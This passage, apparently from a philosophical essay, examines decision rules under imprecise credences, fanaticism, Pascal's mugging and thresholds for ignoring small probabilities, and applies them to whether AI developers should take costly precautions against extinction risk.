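If the evidence doesn't support a single number, a person can have an imprecise credence, which is a set or range of probabilities. Mogensen (2019) illustrates this in *Maximal cluelessness* with an example from the economist Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A person's credence that the next ball drawn will be red should be exactly one third, but her credence that it will be black could reasonably be a range from zero to two thirds.

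The range is not a margin of error around a number she privately believes. Suppose she can bet on red or on black, and either bet pays $100 if it wins. If her credence in black were exactly one third, she would be indifferent between the bets, and raising the prize for black to $101 would make her prefer black. If her credence runs from zero to two thirds, she may still have no preference after the extra dollar. Anthony DiGiovanni, who defends imprecise credences in *Should you go with your best guess?*, treats this insensitivity to small improvements as one of the practical hallmarks of such credences.

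Calculating expected value requires a single probability, so a person with a range needs another rule. Under the *maximality rule*, an option is permissible unless another has a higher expected value on every probability in the range. The bet on red has an expected value of $33, and the bet on black has one anywhere from $0 to $67, so she may take either. Under the *worst-case rule*, which decision theorists call gamma-maximin, she chooses the option whose lowest expected value is highest. She must bet on red, because $33 is more than $0. With *averaging*, she weights each probability in the range and combines them into one number. Equal weights give black a probability of one third, so the two bets have the same expected value.

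These rules can lead to very different decisions about AI. Suppose a developer could take a precaution that halves the risk of extinction, at a cost equivalent to 400,000 lives. At $10 million a life, that is $4 trillion, so the precaution would have to be drastic, more like a long worldwide delay than a round of testing. If eight billion people face a risk *p* of extinction, halving it saves 4 billion × *p* lives in expectation. The precaution breaks even when *p* is 400,000 divided by 4 billion, or one in 10,000.

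| Range of credences in extinction | Maximality rule | Worst-case rule | Averaging (equal weights) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million to one in 20,000 | Must refuse | Must refuse | Must refuse |
| One in a million to 10% | May take or refuse | Must take | Must take |
| 0.1% to 10% | Must take | Must take | Must take |

The rules give different answers only in the middle row, where the range includes the break-even point. At one in a million, the precaution would save 4,000 lives in expectation but lose 400,000. At 10 percent, it would save 400 million. Neither option is better across the whole range, so the maximality rule permits both. The worst-case rule requires her to accept, because at 10 percent the expected deaths are 800 million if she refuses and 400 million, plus the 400,000 lost to the precaution, if she accepts.

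In the bottom row, her highest estimate, 10 percent, is still a hundred times her lowest, 0.1 percent. This uncertainty doesn't change the decision, because even at 0.1 percent the precaution saves four million lives, ten times as many as it loses.

A developer who wants to refuse the precaution because the numbers are unreliable therefore has to adopt the maximality rule and hold a range that extends below the break-even point of one in 10,000. Pointing out that nobody knows the probability doesn't justify such a range, because ignorance widens the range upwards as well as downwards. She needs a positive reason to take very low probabilities seriously, such as several independent arguments that AI cannot destroy humanity. The superforecasters' median estimate, 0.38 percent, is 38 times the break-even point.

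Cheaper precautions are even harder for her to refuse. If she could halve the risk for the equivalent of 4,000 lives, or $40 billion, the precaution would break even at a probability of one in a million. Anyone whose range lay wholly above that probability would have to take the precaution under every rule. However, $40 billion may not be enough to halve the risk.

### Choosing between the rules

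Averaging the estimates as a compromise requires someone to choose the weights, and the result depends on that choice. DiGiovanni illustrates this with a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to one metre. The chance that a cube's side is under half a metre is one half if equal stretches of length get equal weight, but one quarter if equal stretches of face area do. The same problem arises with the range from one in a million to 10 percent. The average is about 5 percent if equal stretches of probability get equal weight, but about 0.9 percent if each power of ten does.

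This hardly matters for the $4 trillion precaution, because both averages are far above one in 10,000. Even a developer who put nearly all her weight on one in a million would have to take the precaution if she gave 10 percent a weight of more than about one in a thousand. The weights are arbitrary, as DiGiovanni says, but a great many choices of weights lead to the same decision.

DiGiovanni also objects that averaging discards information. If a person cannot rank two ways of weighing the evidence, a range describes her state of mind more accurately than a single number does. She might give a number if forced to, but it wouldn't follow that she believed it. DiGiovanni quotes a counterargument from a writer named Lewis, who points out that people who make precise political forecasts do better than chance, so their precision must carry some information. DiGiovanni accepts this for politics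 but doubts that it applies to the distant future, where the causes are unfamiliar and an error in the third decimal place can reverse a decision.

The worst-case rule avoids the choice of weights but makes a person decide by the highest probability of catastrophe in her range. If that were 10 percent, the developer would have to accept any sacrifice below 400 million lives to halve the risk, no matter how much of her evidence pointed to one in a million. Mogensen thinks that rationality may permit such pessimism but surely doesn't require it. He adds that the rule can lead people to pay to avoid free information, which is odd for a cautious person.

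Maximality has its own problem, which Mogensen takes from the philosopher Adam Elga. Bet A pays $15 if some claim is false and loses $10 if it is true. Bet B pays $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5. But suppose a person's credence in the claim runs from 20 to 80 percent. Maximality permits her to decline A, because it loses money on average at 80 percent, and to decline B, because it loses money on average at 20 percent. She can therefore follow the rule each time and still miss a certain gain.

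A developer could make the same mistake with precautions. She might turn down extra research on controlling AI systems because it would be wasted if the problem is too hard to solve in time. She might also turn down preparations for an emergency halt because they would be wasted if the problem can be solved in time. Doing both might be worthwhile in either case. Anyone who uses the maximality rule would do well to judge precautions together before rejecting them one at a time.

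Mogensen knows of no rule that is better than maximality all things considered, but he concludes only that nobody can rule maximality out, not that it is correct.

### When a precaution might backfire

In the example so far, the precaution certainly helps and only the size of the risk is in doubt. People also disagree about whether real precautions help at all, and this uncertainty weakens the argument from expected harm more.

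The developer whose credence in extinction runs from 0.1 to 10 percent had to take the precaution under every rule. That changes if she thinks the precaution could do anything from halving the risk to raising it by a tenth. Maximality then permits her to refuse, since the precaution increases expected deaths on some of her probabilities. The worst-case rule forbids the precaution, because refusing means up to 800 million expected deaths, while accepting means up to 880 million, plus the cost of the precaution. Greater worry about AI would not change this, because a larger risk increases both the harm and the good the precaution might do.

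Mogensen reaches a similar impasse when comparing two charities, even though the choice seems easy for anyone who wants to do the most good. The Against Malaria Foundation pays for bed nets and, by the estimates he cites, saves a young child's life for about $4,500. The Make-A-Wish Foundation spends about $7,500 on average to grant a sick child's wish.

However, saving children also affects the size of the population. The population may end up larger, or it may end up smaller because parents have fewer children when more of them survive. A larger population could put more strain on the environment or produce more inventions, and either might very slightly change the chance of human extinction. If the long-term future matters as much as Bostrom's calculations suggest, that tiny change outweighs the child's life, and nobody knows whether it makes extinction more or less likely. Make-A-Wish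 does more good on some reasonable probabilities, so the maximality rule permits a donor to choose it.

Mogensen expects efforts to prevent extinction to fare no better. He says nobody has good evidence that they work, and that intuitive guesses about what works have a poor record where we can check them. He admits he can't prove a rational person's credences must be so spread out, and he is still inclined to think the usual advice about charities is right.

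His argument depends on giving enormous weight to the far future, which the developer doesn't need to do. If she counts only people alive today, she can ignore how bed nets might affect the population in the year 5000. But she still has to know whether a given precaution makes extinction more or less likely within those people's lifetimes.

For some precautions, it is hard to tell whether they would raise or lower the risk. DiGiovanni uses a pause in AI development only to illustrate this. A pause could give safety research time to catch up and governments time to prepare. It could also come too early, while AI systems are too unlike the dangerous ones for safety researchers to learn much. Chips and ideas might accumulate during the pause and cause a sudden leap when it ended. Careful companies might obey it while careless ones continued. DiGiovanni imagines someone who has thought about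 all this at length and can't say whether a pause would raise or lower the risk. If forced to guess, she would say "lower". Then she learns that an open letter calling for a pause, which had 34,000 signatures, has gained 6,000 more. This gives her slightly more reason to favour a pause, but it would be strange if it settled the question.

Narayanan and Kapoor have the same doubt about policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that such limits would leave the world reliant on a few companies' models, so a single flaw or leak could do great damage. But in their earlier essay on probabilities, they wrote that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. A reader's comment beneath that essay asks how they can be confident of this if nobody can estimate the risk. The question is fair because their criticism of other people's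 numbers also applies to their own prediction.

They do name many measures that they expect to help however AI turns out, including early warning systems, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and more research on AI risks. One can invent a story in which any of these backfires, such as incident reports teaching attackers something. But these stories are much less plausible than those about a pause, and a developer can reasonably leave them out of her range of credences. If she does, maximality may require her to report incidents while permitting her to reject a pause.

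### Does maximality permit too much?

Suppose a person's credence that a pause would reduce the risk runs from 45 to 65 percent, and that a pause would do as much harm if it backfired as good if it worked. At 65 percent she should support it, and at 45 percent she should oppose it. The maximality rule therefore permits her to campaign for a pause, campaign against it or do neither, even though three quarters of her range favors a pause. The rule would permit the same options if her range ran from 5 to 95 percent. Since there is a reasonable case against almost any large policy, critics worry that the rule would permit nearly anything. Some philosophers, including Richard Chappell, conclude that people should not have such indeterminate beliefs.

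DiGiovanni replies that the rule works well for ordinary aims. On any sensible probabilities, wandering blindly in the road is more dangerous than using the pavement, so the rule still requires a person who wants to avoid injury to use the pavement. He thinks the trouble comes from the much more ambitious aim of doing what is best for everyone, for ever. This reply works better for Mogensen's charities than for the pause, because wanting the people alive today to survive the next few decades is an ordinary aim, and the pause is hard to assess even by that aim.

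He also objects to adopting more definite beliefs just because the advice that follows from vaguer ones is unwelcome. If the evidence leaves someone unable to say whether a pause would help, her wish for clearer guidance isn't further evidence. That seems right, but Chappell's conclusion would be better supported if he could show that she has overlooked evidence, for example by asking whether she really takes the 45 percent as seriously as the 65. Many people who answered that question honestly would find that their range had been too wide.

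DiGiovanni's most useful reply for a developer is that a developer can have reasons to act besides expected value. Where the maximality rule permits several options, she can choose among them on other moral grounds. The developer in the middle row of the table might refuse the $4 trillion precaution without breaking the rule, yet still owe it to the people she endangers. A duty of care could settle her choice because everyone agrees that the precaution makes those people safer, but it can't settle whether to pause for someone who has no idea if a pause would protect people or endanger them. DiGiovanni similarly argues that duties to prevent future atrocities give no guidance to a person whose efforts could just as easily make things worse.

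### Rough probabilities in practice

The philosopher Huw Price thinks critics of the numbers are asking for something risk management has never had. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) discusses the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The day before, engineers at the company that supplied its booster rockets had warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals fail. They had no large statistical trials to cite. NASA officials objected to the warning, and the company's managers overruled the engineers.

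NASA also had no agreed figure for the general risk. Its managers said they aimed for a chance of catastrophic failure of one in 100,000, while the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put it at about one in 100 launches. The figures differed by a factor of a thousand, even though NASA had already flown the machine. Yet somebody had to decide whether to launch, and waiting was also a decision. Price writes that where people can't avoid a choice, "there is no alternative to working with these rough materials."

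Price, who generally holds that worse disasters deserve attention at lower probabilities, says that AI differs from the shuttle only in degree. The difference is large, as he partly concedes, because the *Challenger* engineers had designed the part they were worried about, whereas nobody has yet built the AI systems that might destroy humanity. This justifies a wider range of probabilities, but a developer can still act on a wide range if the precaution is worthwhile at every probability in it. Price's answer is less helpful to someone weighing up a pause in AI development, who must also consider whether the pause itself would make catastrophe more likely. NASA did not have to consider whether waiting for a warmer day would make the shuttle's seals more likely to fail.

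## Fanaticism: whether the argument proves too much

Even a developer who accepts rough probabilities may object to premise 2, which relies on multiplying a small probability by the lives of everyone on Earth. Critics say this reasoning proves too much, because if a large enough harm always makes up for a small probability, then anyone who can describe a terrible enough disaster can tell everyone else what to do.

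### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that someone who doubts God's existence should still live as a believer. If God exists, she gains an eternity in heaven, and if not, she has lost only some worldly pleasures. An infinite reward multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so the argument works as well for a person who thinks the chance that God exists is one in a trillion as for a person who thinks it is one half.

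Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment Bostrom published in 2009, involves a finite reward. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022) continues the story. A stranger in a dark alley tells Pascal that he has magical powers and will grant him 1,000 quadrillion days of happy life in exchange for his wallet. If Pascal's credence that the stranger will deliver is one in a quadrillion, the offer has an expected value of 1,000 happy days, or nearly three years, which is probably worth more than his wallet. If Pascal is more doubtful, the stranger can promise more. Pascal could reply that bigger promises are harder to believe, but this protects him only if his credence falls at least as fast as the promises grow.

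The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson gives a more realistic example in *In defence of fanaticism* (2022). A donor can give $2,000 to a charity that distributes bed nets, which will certainly prevent one death from malaria, or she can fund research into running minds on positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future of the universe. The research will almost certainly achieve nothing, but if it succeeds, it could make room for an enormous number of blissful lives. Even if her donation had only a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of making the difference, the research would have the higher expected value as long as more than 10¹⁰⁰ lives were at stake. But if she funded it, someone would die of malaria whom she could have saved, and her donation would almost certainly achieve nothing.

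Fanaticism is the general view that such choices are correct. Wilkinson defines it as the claim that, for every probability *ε* above zero and every finite value *v*, there is some value *V* large enough that a person is rationally required to prefer a chance *ε* of *V*, with nothing otherwise, to *v* for certain. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, also includes harms, so that for every bad outcome, a tiny chance of some extreme disaster is even worse. Anyone who ranks options by expected value and thinks value has no upper limit is committed to fanaticism about goods, because the chance of *V* has the higher expected value whenever *V* is greater than *v* divided by *ε*.

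### Reckless, timid or going in circles

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that fanaticism is surprisingly hard to avoid, though most people's first reaction is that it must be wrong. In its example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to trade it for a ticket that has a 99.9 percent chance of giving ten years. He then offers a hundred years, and so on, with each trade multiplying the prize by ten and the chance of getting it by 0.999.

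| Trades accepted | Years of happy life if the ticket works | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 10 | 10 billion | 99.0% |
| 1,000 | 1 followed by 1,000 zeros | 37% |
| 10,000 | 1 followed by 10,000 zeros | About one in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 1 followed by 50,000 zeros | Less than one in 10²¹ |

Every trade looks like a bargain, but a person who accepts all 50,000 will almost certainly die that night.

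She could accept that the last ticket is the best. Beckstead and Thomas call this view *reckless*, and it is nearly the same as fanaticism.

She could also stop somewhere, perhaps after ten trades, when she has a 99 percent chance of ten billion years. But the devil could raise the prize as high as he liked, so to stop there she has to hold that no number of years would make up for a fall in the probability from 99.0 to 98.9 percent. Beckstead and Thomas call this view *timid*.

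She could instead agree that each ticket is better than the one before but deny that the last is better than the first. That means giving up *transitivity*, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. The devil can then exploit her, because she will pay a small fee for each of the 50,000 trades, pay again to swap the last ticket for the original, and be ready to start over.

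These are the only options, and the problem doesn't depend on the devil's numbers. A long enough series of slight reductions will lower a probability from certainty to nearly zero. Unless one of these reductions is too large for any prize to outweigh, transitivity implies that the bottom row of the table is better than the top.

Francis, in a summary of the paper, gives an everyday example of each extreme. It would be timid to run out of toilet paper rather than risk being killed by a car on the way to the shops, and reckless to borrow £20,000 from a loan shark for the deposit on a party to celebrate winning tomorrow's lottery.

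The same chain exists for harms, which matter more here because extinction is a harm. It starts with one certain death, followed by a 99.9 percent chance of ten deaths, a 99.8 percent chance of a hundred, and so on. Each prospect seems worse than the last. A timid person has to say that at some point a far larger disaster, at almost the same probability, is no worse. Beckstead and Thomas find this even harder to accept than timidity about goods. An extra year of happiness might matter less to someone who has already had a billion of them, but extra years of misery don't seem to become less bad as they add up.

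### The case for accepting fanaticism

Wilkinson concludes that fanaticism is easier to accept than the consequences of denying it. One of his arguments, the Indology Objection, concerns facts that have no bearing on the choice. Suppose a donor rejects fanaticism and prefers saving one life for certain to a tiny chance of creating a vast number. She doesn't know how much happiness there was in ancient India, and her donation cannot change it. But if she cares about the total value of everything that ever happens, this unknown amount counts toward that total whichever option she picks.

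If she is uncertain enough about India, and in the right way, the long shot is at least as likely as the safe option to reach any given total, and more likely to reach some totals. That looks like a decisive reason to choose it. Yet she knows that if historians told her the true amount, whatever it was, she would go back to the safe option. So she must either choose something she knows she would reject if she learned more, or ignore what looked like a decisive reason.

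In *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (2023), Tarsney points out that real choices are rarely between a sure thing and a long shot. A voter's favourite candidate already has some chance of winning, and one more vote increases it very slightly. Someone who works on extinction risk also makes a small change to a probability that may be fairly large. A person who finds fanaticism absurd should find it just as absurd to give up a sure benefit for a tiny change in probability. But Tarsney proves that anyone who always refuses such trades will have circular preferences, as long as every outcome could be better and she prefers better outcomes to worse ones.

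A die with 1,000 faces shows how this happens. Face 1 pays one year of happy life, face 2 pays two years, and so on up to face 1,000. Somebody offers to add a year to every face except the top one, which would drop from 1,000 years to one. A person who values a sure extra year above any one-in-1,000 shift in probability, however much is at stake, should accept. The face that used to pay 999 years now pays 1,000, and she gets the same offer again. After 1,000 trades, each of which she thought an improvement, every face pays what it paid at the start. If she ignored only much smaller shifts, say one in a trillion, the die would need more faces, but she would still end up where she began.

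Fanaticism has serious problems of its own. One comes from the St Petersburg gamble, in which a player flips a coin until it lands tails. She wins two units of value if that happens on the first flip, four on the second, eight on the third, and so on. Each possibility adds one unit to the expected value (½ × 2, ¼ × 4, ...), so the total is infinite even though every prize is finite. A player who maximizes expected value would therefore give up any winnings to play again. Beckstead and Thomas show that any reckless view leads to a similar gamble, unless it breaks an even more basic principle about comparing outcomes.

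They also show that fanaticism leads back to Pascal's wager. If a tiny chance of a long enough finite life is better than any sure thing, the same tiny chance of an infinite life must be at least as good. Suppose our descendants are nearly certain that an infinite payoff is impossible, and they can spend their resources either on building an excellent society or on looking for the payoff anyway. Fanatics would probably keep looking as long as they had any doubt.

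Wilkinson mostly accepts this. In a discussion of his paper, *If you accept Fanaticism, how do you respond to Pascal's wager*, he says he would take the wager in the moral case, where the payoff isn't just for oneself. He thinks people can probably resist muggings because the mugger is acting strategically to get what he wants, but admits he has no concrete proposal for how.

In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, Tarsney (2026) argues that rationality permits a range of attitudes to extreme risks and rules out only the most thorough versions of fanaticism and its opposite. If he is right, a developer may reasonably refuse to base her decisions on a one-in-a-quadrillion possibility, but she can't claim that everyone else must do the same.

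### Ignoring small probabilities

An old way of avoiding fanaticism is to treat every probability below some threshold as zero. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon put the threshold at one in 10,000. According to *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, he chose it because it was the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day, a chance that reasonable people usually ignore. His contemporary Condorcet had a similar reason for choosing one in 144,768.

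The philosopher Bradley Monton revived the idea of ignoring very small probabilities in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019). He argues that always maximizing expected utility will sometimes make people very likely to end up "poor and on death's door" for no good reason. Monton's own threshold is one in two quadrillion, though he thinks people may set theirs differently within reason. Buffon's is 200 billion times higher, which suggests how little agreement there is about where to set the threshold.

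The more serious problem, which Barrington (2022) raises in *Deontological decision theory*, is that a person who ignores improbable outcomes will act differently depending on how someone describes the possibilities to her. Suppose a developer puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 1 percent and then lists 1,000 equally likely ways it could happen, such as an engineered virus or an attack on power grids. Each has a probability of one in 100,000, which is below Buffon's threshold. If she ignores each of them for that reason, she ends up ignoring the entire 1 percent risk, although nothing about AI has changed.

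Lewis, in *Most\*, small probabilities aren't pascalian*, gives an everyday example. He estimates that crossing a road without looking carries a risk of serious injury of about eight in a million. Someone who crossed one road a day this way for 80 years would have roughly a one in five chance of being seriously hurt. Anyone who ignores risks below a threshold therefore has to decide whether the threshold applies to a single crossing or to a lifetime of them.

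Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version, *tail discounting*. A person ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the extremes at each end, up to some small total probability. The 1,000 ways for AI to destroy humanity are now grouped at the bad end, where their probabilities add up to 1 percent. A developer who ignores only the worst one in 10,000 of outcomes must therefore still account for nearly all of that risk.

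However, this version gives strange results near the threshold. Creating 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below the threshold would be no better than creating a single life with a probability just above it. Barrington adds that people who ignore possibilities below the threshold become indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one. A developer whose credence in catastrophe had dropped below her threshold would have no reason to reduce the risk further, even if she could do so for a dollar.

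Thresholds still have defenders. Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* points out that they give sensible answers in the cases that make fanaticism look absurd, and keep the simplicity of expected value above the threshold. This is a fair defence of a practical rule for busy people. The rule would be more convincing as a theory of rational choice if there were a good way to decide which possibilities to group together.

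### Putting a limit on value

Another way to avoid fanaticism is to hold that value has a limit. If ten billion years of happy life are already nearly as good as any number of years can be, the devil's later offers add almost nothing, and it makes sense to stop trading. The mugger fails for the same reason, since beyond a certain point he can't improve his offer by adding more days.

Beckstead and Thomas illustrate a problem with limiting value this way by comparing two bets on a coin toss. In the first, heads brings ten billion happy years and tails brings an hour of misery. In the second, heads brings 10⁸⁰ happy years and tails brings an hour and one second of misery. If happy years beyond the first ten billion add almost no value, the first bet is better, because the extra second of misery outweighs all the extra happiness. They also object that the value of helping someone would depend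 on how close the world already is to the limit. Lifting hundreds of millions of people out of poverty could be trivial because many good things had happened long ago in remote galaxies.

Putting a limit on how bad a disaster can be can lead someone to prefer a much larger disaster to a smaller one that is slightly more likely. Suppose she thinks no disaster can be worse than the deaths of 80 million people, or 1 percent of humanity. She would then prefer a 98 percent chance that all eight billion people die to a 99 percent chance that 80 million do. Very few people who want to avoid fanaticism would accept that.

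Even a limit that low wouldn't defeat premise 2. If extinction is only as bad as 80 million deaths, a 1 percent chance of it has the same expected harm as 800,000 deaths. If the limit were higher than eight billion deaths, and each death below it counted about as much as the last, the original calculation would be almost unchanged.

### How small the risk would have to be

The charge of fanaticism doesn't apply to a 1 percent risk of extinction, because that risk is above every proposed threshold for ignoring small probabilities. Buffon's threshold is the highest of these, at one in 10,000, and 1 percent is a hundred times higher. The superforecasters' median of 0.38 percent and the 0.12 percent given by the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's smaller project are also well above it. Even the strong optimist's estimate in Cappelen and colleagues' model is exactly one in 10,000,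 equal to Buffon's threshold.

Ordinary judgement also supports refusing a small risk of catastrophe. Häggström's *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025) opens with a taxi driver who offers to save five minutes by jumping a rising bridge, at a 1 percent risk of killing everyone in the car. A passenger can refuse that offer without falling for Pascal's mugging.

Lewis argues that the same is true of much smaller risks. He sometimes hears people say that working on an extinction risk they put at one in 1,000 or one in 10,000 would mean falling for Pascal's wager. He replies that society routinely guards against one-in-a-million risks and considers this prudent. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and Lewis thinks that fewer than one flight in a million crashes fatally because of engine failure. Airlines still fit more than one engine, train pilots for engine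 failure in simulators, and expect them to plan for it before every take-off. Similarly, buildings collapse perhaps once per million years of use, yet people still take careful inspection seriously.

These comparisons have a weakness. Airlines operate millions of flights a year, so a one-in-a-million risk per flight would cause several crashes every year if nobody reduced it. An AI catastrophe with a one-in-a-million chance would most likely never happen. Lewis's asteroid example is closer in this respect. He puts the chance that a "planet killer" hits the Earth at between one in a million and one in ten million per century, and most people are glad that astronomers watch for such asteroids. But astronomers can measure that risk, whereas nobody can show that the risk from AI is one in a million rather than one in a thousand or one in a billion.

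Lewis accepts that society may be spending too much to reduce some of these dangers, and that slightly less safe flights might be worth the savings. But he thinks we should find out by calculating, not dismiss a risk from the start because it is small. He sets his limit at one in a million to be cautious, and says that a probability such as 10⁻⁶⁰ may call for a different approach.

Häggström is less sure about a one-in-a-million risk. Writing just before OpenAI released GPT-5, he supposed that the release had that chance of killing everyone. That amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". He says the figure deserves very serious weight, but he thinks the argument comes close to Pascal's wager. Because decision theorists still disagree about such cases, he declines to call the release wrong based on the calculation alone.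 He also declines to say how large the benefits would have to be to justify it.

His caution seems reasonable. One in a million is below Buffon's and Condorcet's thresholds but two billion times higher than Monton's, so people who believe in thresholds disagree about whether a risk this small can be ignored. It doesn't follow that a developer with this credence may do nothing. If she could remove a tenth of the risk, she would save 800 lives in expectation. She would need a special theory of small probabilities to justify refusing a cheap precaution that did this, and the available theories have serious problems. She may not need such a theory to refuse an expensive precaution, because its cost could outweigh its expected benefit.

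Almost nobody thinks a 10⁻³⁰ risk of AI catastrophe deserves attention. Häggström says he wouldn't object to releasing GPT-5 if that were its chance of ending civilisation. He thinks he runs a greater risk of starting a global catastrophe whenever he crosses a street, since small accidents can have enormous consequences. For example, a wrong turn and a chance meeting in Sarajevo in 1914 helped start the First World War.

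If we count only people alive today, expected value gives the same answer without any threshold or limit. Eight billion lives multiplied by 10⁻³⁰ is far less than a trillionth of a life. Fanaticism is the view that, for any given probability, some stake is large enough to make up for it, and eight billion lives are far too few at 10⁻³⁰. The argument from expected harm therefore doesn't require fanaticism. It also has a stopping point, because once the probability of extinction falls below one in eight billion, removing the risk completely saves less than one life in expectation.

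This doesn't rule out paying every mugger. At $10 million a life, humanity is worth $80 quadrillion. Suppose a stranger threatens to destroy the world unless he gets $100. On a simple calculation, paying him is worthwhile if the chance that it would prevent extinction seems higher than one in 800 trillion. Monton's threshold is lower still, so it wouldn't exclude a probability between the two.

But the stranger has given no reason to think that paying him makes the world safer. He might use the money to carry out his threat, and other people might copy him once they heard that it worked. A developer who tests her system before releasing it isn't rewarding anyone for threatening her, and her reason for concern doesn't come only from someone who gains if she believes it. Several precautions, unlike his demand, come with a plausible explanation of how they would help.

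### Astronomical numbers of future people

Counting future people removes the point at which a probability becomes too small to matter. Häggström replaces the eight billion people alive today with Bostrom's conservative estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives. At a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, the expected loss then rises from 8,000 lives to ten billion, more than the number of people now alive. Bostrom also gives much larger estimates, which assume that people settle other galaxies or live as digital minds. One is that the future could hold the equivalent of at least 10⁵² human lives.

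The precaution in the previous section halves the risk of extinction at a cost equivalent to 4,000 lives. The table shows the credence in extinction at which it breaks even, for different numbers of lives at stake.

| Lives at stake | Break-even credence |
|---|---|
| 8 billion (people alive today) | One in a million |
| 10¹⁶ | About one in a trillion |
| 10⁵² | About one in 10⁴⁸ |

With 10⁵² lives at stake, the precaution is worth taking even if the probability of catastrophe is 10⁻³⁰, a chance nearly everyone would ignore. Häggström says that anyone who took such calculations literally would find it hard to cross the street.

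The worry also applies to people who think the risk is 1 percent or higher. Suppose a critic accepts that a 1 percent chance of killing everyone alive calls for serious testing. If 10⁵² future lives are at stake, lowering that 1 percent by 10⁻³⁰ saves 10²² lives in expectation, more than a trillion times the present population. Any project with a remote connection to AI safety could then outweigh every hospital in the world. The change in probability is tiny even though the critic's credence in catastrophe isn't, and Tarsney's point was that this should trouble anyone who dislikes fanaticism. The critic can consistently accept the calculation with eight billion lives and refuse to act on the one with 10⁵².

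Tarsney quotes Bostrom's claim that, even if the figure of 10⁵² lives has only a 1 percent chance of being correct, cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. Bostrom's own inputs give an answer ten billion times larger. When an error that large doesn't change the conclusion, the calculation isn't much use for deciding how much to spend.

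Ignoring small probabilities helps critics of precaution less than one might expect. According to a summary of Petra Kosonen's *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, discounting them protects people from Pascal's mugging, but Kosonen argues that the case for longtermism survives such discounting. If the risk of extinction is 1 percent, it is far above any proposed threshold, so a critic would have to apply the threshold to the tiny change in risk that a given project makes. Whether thresholds apply to one person's contribution is disputed.

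She might instead doubt whether merely possible people matter in this way. Beckstead and Thomas show that this doubt may not be enough. Suppose she treats moral uncertainty like factual uncertainty and gives a credence of only one in a thousand to the view that all future lives count fully. A thousandth of 10⁵² is still 10⁴⁹ lives. More generally, on this approach, any credence above zero in a reckless view makes a person's own preferences reckless. Beckstead and Thomas suggest that this could be a reason to reject the approach. Some philosophers hold instead that people should follow the moral view they find most likely.

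A developer who puts the risk at 1 percent can take precautions without settling any of this. Häggström has some sympathy for longtermism, but like Nanda, he has come to think that bringing in future lives is an unnecessary step in arguing for action on AI.

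## Each developer's small share of the risk

A 1 percent chance of extinction exceeds every proposed threshold for ignoring small risks, but that figure describes AI development as a whole. Thousands of people at several companies contribute to that development, through dozens of models. An engineer could accept this estimate and still think her own share of the risk is too small to worry about.

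Suppose 10,000 people work on advanced AI and each adds one in a million to the probability of extinction. Together they add 1 percent, which means 80 million expected deaths. If anyone may ignore a chance as small as one in a million, all 10,000 may carry on as before, and nobody has a reason to reduce the combined risk.

Each person's share still comes to 8,000 expected deaths. An engineer who could remove a hundredth of her share with an extra week of testing would save 80 lives in expectation, worth $800 million at $10 million a life. Real shares would be much less equal, since some people's work adds far more danger than others' and some reduces it. But for anyone who judges risks by expected deaths, the reason to take care shrinks in proportion to their share and never suddenly drops to zero.

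### Parfit's nuclear engineer

In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) calls ignoring very small chances a mistake in "moral mathematics". His first example is a voter in a large, closely contested American state, who on the estimates he cites has about a one in 100 million chance of deciding a presidential election. With 200 million Americans, the expected benefit of voting for the better candidate is twice what that candidate's victory would be worth to the average American. If voting takes time and trouble worth $20, it is worthwhile for an altruist who thinks the better candidate would benefit the average American by more than $10.

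Parfit then turns to accidents, allowing that a person may reasonably disregard a one-in-a-million risk of causing a single death. Hardly anyone would say the same of a nuclear engineer whose mistake had that chance of killing a million people. Suppose engineers did ignore such chances, and 100 reactors each had 1,000 components, every one with a one-in-a-million chance per day of failing catastrophically. The engineers would run that risk 100,000 times a day and could expect a catastrophe about every ten days.

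Parfit therefore thinks a small chance matters when it threatens very many people or when people take it very many times. Both are true of the 10,000 AI workers. He goes further and says that when the stakes are very high, nobody should ignore any chance, however small. The reactor example shows that one in a million is too high a threshold for ignoring a risk when running reactors, but it doesn't support this stronger claim, which would lead back to fanaticism.

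### What a threshold applies to

Each of the 10,000 workers adds a risk only a hundredth the size of Buffon's threshold of one in 10,000. If the workers could apply that threshold to their own contributions, they could all ignore the risk. A much lower threshold largely avoids this problem. Splitting a 1 percent risk into parts smaller than Monton's threshold of one in two quadrillion would take more than 20 trillion acts, or two billion for each worker. At one act per second, that would take each worker more than 60 years.

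Under the *de minimis* principle, people may ignore risks below some threshold. Lundgren and Stefánsson argue in *Against the De Minimis Principle* (2020) that no threshold is satisfactory. They point out that any sensible version of the principle must account for how many people face the risk. In a world of 10²⁰ people, a one-in-a-trillion risk of death for each would kill about 100 million.

But then the decision depends on which people the regulator groups together. Suppose she ignores a one-in-a-million risk of death whenever fewer than 10,000 people face it. She would accept a new chemical with that risk in any town of 1,000 people. If she assessed 10,000 such towns separately, she would accept it in all of them, even though about ten people would die and the chance that nobody died would be less than one in 20,000.

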